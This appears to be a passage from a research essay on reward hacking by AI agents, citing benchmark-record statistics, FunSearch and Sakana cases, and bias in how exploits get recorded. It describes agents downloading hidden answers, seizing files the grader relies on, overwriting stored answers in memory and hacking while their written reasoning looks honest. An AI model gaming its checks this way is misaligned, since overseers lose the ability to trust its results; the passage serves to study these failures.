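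Agents often turn to exploits partway through a task. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied records of agents working on three benchmarks. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the record and the median first success at 76%, usually after legitimate work. Of the 314 records with reward hacking, 80 contained more than one separate exploit. Some exploits combined several weaknesses. For example, an agent might gain control of a file that the evaluation relied on and then use it to influence the reward.

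These timings are consistent with an agent that looks for another method when honest work stalls, but they don't establish why any particular agent switched. In one task, some agents built an honest solution and others downloaded the hidden answers. Both approaches earned the same reward, so the exploit scored no higher than honest work that succeeded.

Search is much less effective when the agent cannot check its guesses. Roughly a fifth of the exploits in Zheng's records seem to have relied on a weakness that the evaluator did not have. Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answers to a web-browsing benchmark, and 16 of them failed. An agent that can see only its own files may therefore miss a flaw in a hidden grader.

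Some exploits don't depend on visible reasoning. Some of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained learned to hack while their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This happened more often when training more strongly penalised moving away from the starting policy. The researchers suggest that these models may have memorised the exploit. A search could find an exploit first, and training could then reinforce it until the model uses it without further search.

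Mathematics is a useful comparison because a correct proof or construction is valuable however rarely a model would produce it. The cap set problem asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short programs that construct such sets. An automatic evaluator scored each program, and the model then modified the best ones. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. The search still produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the size of cap sets.

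The FunSearch run that found the mathematical result also found flaws in the software that checked its programs. Some programs changed their own inputs or returned unusual values that confused the evaluator. At one point, the search found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Dharna and colleagues note that AI systems have since solved important open problems on their own. So a solution's rarity among a model's first answers only weakly limits whether the model can reach it by searching and checking.

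### How cases enter the record

Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 69% of their 456 records, but this is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because they selected the records from more than 31,000 public runs and some of the exploits came from agents that researchers had prompted to hack. Of the 31,482 runs from two of the three benchmarks, they confirmed hacking in 62, or 0.2%. The true rate could be much higher, because they did not examine every run in the same detail.

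Collections of cases are even more selective. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour, so their collection excludes training runs in which nothing unusual happened. Evaluators also return to tasks where problems have already appeared. METR's rates were 1% to 2% on broad sets of tasks but 80% on a single early benchmark, so generalizing from the most exploitable tasks would greatly overstate the overall rate.

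Records also leave out exploits that models used but nobody noticed. Sakana AI built an agent to speed up programs for graphics chips. One of the agent's programs did no calculation. The reference program had left the correct answer in memory, and the evaluator read it from there. Sakana released the results without noticing the exploit, which independent researchers found afterwards. An exploit that leaves an obvious trace, such as a deleted test, is more likely to be recorded than one that produces a plausible answer.

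The most important omission for the smoothness argument is the exploits that training missed. Suppose a simulator contains 10 broad exploits that work almost everywhere and 990 narrow ones that require a rare combination of details. If training finds 8 broad exploits and 10 narrow ones, it has missed 20% of the broad exploits and 99% of the narrow ones. But more than half of the recorded exploits will be narrow, so a reader might conclude that narrowness offers no protection. The developers would still have to deal with the 10 narrow exploits, any of which could be serious.

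Researchers usually discover that a policy missed an exploit only when another method finds it, as happened with the yellow mold in NetHack and the adversaries that beat KataGo. Even then, the available evidence rarely shows how often the earlier policy sampled the exploit, and without that, they can't tell whether the policy failed to explore or failed to learn.
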